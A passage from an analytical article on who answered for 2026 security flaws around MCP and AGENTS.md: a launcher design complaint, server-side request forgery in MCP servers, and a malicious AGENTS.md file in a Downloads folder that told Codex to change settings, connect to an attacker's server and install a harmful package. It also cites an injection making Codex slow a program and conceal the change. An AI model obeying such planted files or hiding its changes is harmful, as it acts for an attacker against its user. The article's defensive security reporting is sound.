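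Other developers thought OX had overstated its case. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite called the report worth reading but warned that the headline suggested a broader problem than the researchers had found, since an MCP server isn't vulnerable simply because it uses MCP.

Anthropic's answer works well for a program on one person's laptop, where the user chooses the servers, but less well for a website that thousands of strangers can use. An SDK could handle both by starting only servers listed in a prepared file unless the developer turned on a more permissive setting. Some developers would turn it on without thinking, and existing products that accept commands from users would need changes. But the default would protect developers who never meant to give strangers access to the launcher. A safer default has already worked for the servers that Smithery hosts.

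MCP's maintainers could also have provided this control themselves, by changing the launcher in the official SDKs without rewriting the specification.

#### Who answered for MCP

The donation had changed who owned MCP's name, but the researchers took their complaint to Anthropic, which had created the protocol. In April 2026 OX still described MCP as "created and maintained by Anthropic". Anthropic replied, but OX's account doesn't mention a response from AAIF, the Linux Foundation or the core maintainers who work for other companies.

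The maintainers may have discussed the report in Model Context Protocol's private channels, which are mainly for security incidents and conduct matters. But they have to record their decisions, so there should be a public record of any formal decision not to change the launcher.

The project's security policy is the closest it has come to stating a position, but the policy doesn't fully address OX's report. The published summary covers attacks between an assistant and a server, whereas OX described an outsider who can supply the launch command. Two months after OX's report, the Security Interest Group's charter included the isolation of STDIO servers in the group's remit and listed work on how the SDKs handle vulnerability reports as "in progress", but neither item commits anyone to changing the launcher.

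### The same mistake at Google, JPMorgan and two governments

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported his findings directly to the organisations that wrote the affected servers. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), he announced in October that five of them had fixed their servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

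All five had a form of server-side request forgery. Many MCP servers fetch web pages or data for an agent. If a server doesn't check where an address leads, somebody who can influence the agent may get the server to contact a system that outsiders can't reach directly. In the hospital, for example, a server meant to look up medical articles might be made to open an internal records page.

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. It affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and received a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. Google added checks on the addresses the software may contact, and its security advisory credits Mohiuddin.

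JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. One fetched only from approved websites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the software from an Amazon Web Services project that didn't fetch caller-supplied addresses. Mohiuddin rated the unrestricted fetching as a medium-severity flaw and wrote that JPMorgan had confirmed and fixed it. Weaviate limited one of its modules to Google's own addresses.

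In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would make this mistake, because he thought the cause was structural. The five repairs are consistent with his prediction, but they aren't a strong test of it. Programmers made the same error in web software long before MCP existed, so a search of another kind of software might also find it at a bank and a government. A better test would compare MCP servers with similar services that don't use MCP. JPMorgan's other tool had the necessary check, so MCP doesn't force anyone to make the mistake.

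Google confirmed its own repairs in an advisory, but much of what Stanciuc reports about the other repairs comes from Mohiuddin. Mohiuddin also said that five MCP servers run by the US federal government still had unresolved findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

Mohiuddin took the broader argument to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which doesn't control MCP. In June, under the name Anas Mohiuddin Syed, he submitted a draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). It describes recurring flaws in MCP servers and also describes mcp-safeguard, a free tool for detecting them. The draft was an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, and it was due to expire on 3 December.

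MCP's specification has mandatory rules for servers that use OAuth, so the draft's claim that it "does not define normative security requirements" is too strong. But those rules control who may use a server, and would not have stopped an authorised agent from making JPMorgan's server connect to an unsafe address.

### Instructions in a Downloads folder

When coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex start work in a folder, they read AGENTS.md, the instruction file whose format AAIF hosts. The format depends on the user controlling the folder's contents.

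On 22 October 2026 Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for Codex to change its settings, connect to an MCP server the attacker had chosen and install a harmful software package. Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before the package ran.

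Forever didn't know how the file had got there, but showed that a website could have put it there, because browsers can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that BleepingComputer, a security news site, tried Forever's demonstration page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notification, while Brave asked for permission first. The file has no effect until the user starts an agent in that folder.

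When Forever ran the file on an isolated computer, Codex launched the program specified in the file in more than 90% of attempts. In most of these tests, the program was harmless and opened a calculator. Forever also wrote a similar file for Claude Code that changed Claude Code's settings in about half of the tests and exposed the user's login token. Nobody had found this second file on a customer's machine.

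These results come from Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*. Forever's estimate of how many companies are at risk is also unclear. It reports in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured had employees using such agents at all.

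#### Was there anything to patch?

Forever argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as intended. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public response from either company by 2 November. The registry that hosted the harmful package had removed it, which stopped that package but not the method.

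OpenAI had already rejected a related complaint. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described how a compromised software library could write an AGENTS.md file that made Codex slow down a program and hide the change. According to a summary on daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add much to the risk of using a compromised library.

That is a reasonable answer to NVIDIA, because a compromised library can already run code on the user's computer. It doesn't settle Forever's case, because a text file from a website can't normally run anything, so the attacker gains a new ability when an agent follows it. Operating systems already ask users before running a program from the internet, and agent makers could similarly ask before an agent follows an instruction file that a browser saved. Codex follows AGENTS.md only in trusted folders,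 but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI could make an exception for that folder.

Another incident that month shows how quickly a company can act when it controls distribution. On 29 October somebody published a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, a code editor. It was available for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimated it affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor removed it, temporarily closed the whole marketplace and replaced its security keys. Cursor couldn't clean up every computer that had installed the extension, but it could stop new downloads without anyone else's agreement. Debian, Fedora and GitHub had similar control over distribution in the xz case.

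### Who was told and who made the repairs

| Case | Who was told | Who made repairs | Change to a specification | AAIF's public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDIO launcher | Anthropic and the developers of affected products | Developers of at least three products | Anthropic declined to change MCP's design | None known |
| Unsafe addresses in MCP servers | The organisations that wrote the servers | Google, JPMorgan, Weaviate, the French directorate and Tangerang | None known | None known |
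| AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder | The public, through Forever's report | The package registry removed the harmful package | None known | None known |

AAIF's silence is easiest to defend in Mohiuddin's case. JPMorgan wrote the faulty tool and could repair it, so a statement from the foundation would have added little. But all five organisations faced much the same problem. MCP's maintainers could add a safe way of fetching web addresses to the official SDKs, and AAIF's board could pay someone to write it. Other developers could then use tested code instead of each writing their own check.

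After OX's report, the board could similarly have paid for a trial version of a restricted STDIO launcher and a count of the products the change would break. That would have given both sides better evidence than an unexplained estimate of 200,000 vulnerable systems.

AAIF hosts AGENTS.md, the format that the attacker exploited. The format's maintainers could recommend that agents ask the user before obeying an instruction file from the web. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have seats on AAIF's board, would have to build that step into Codex and Claude Code.
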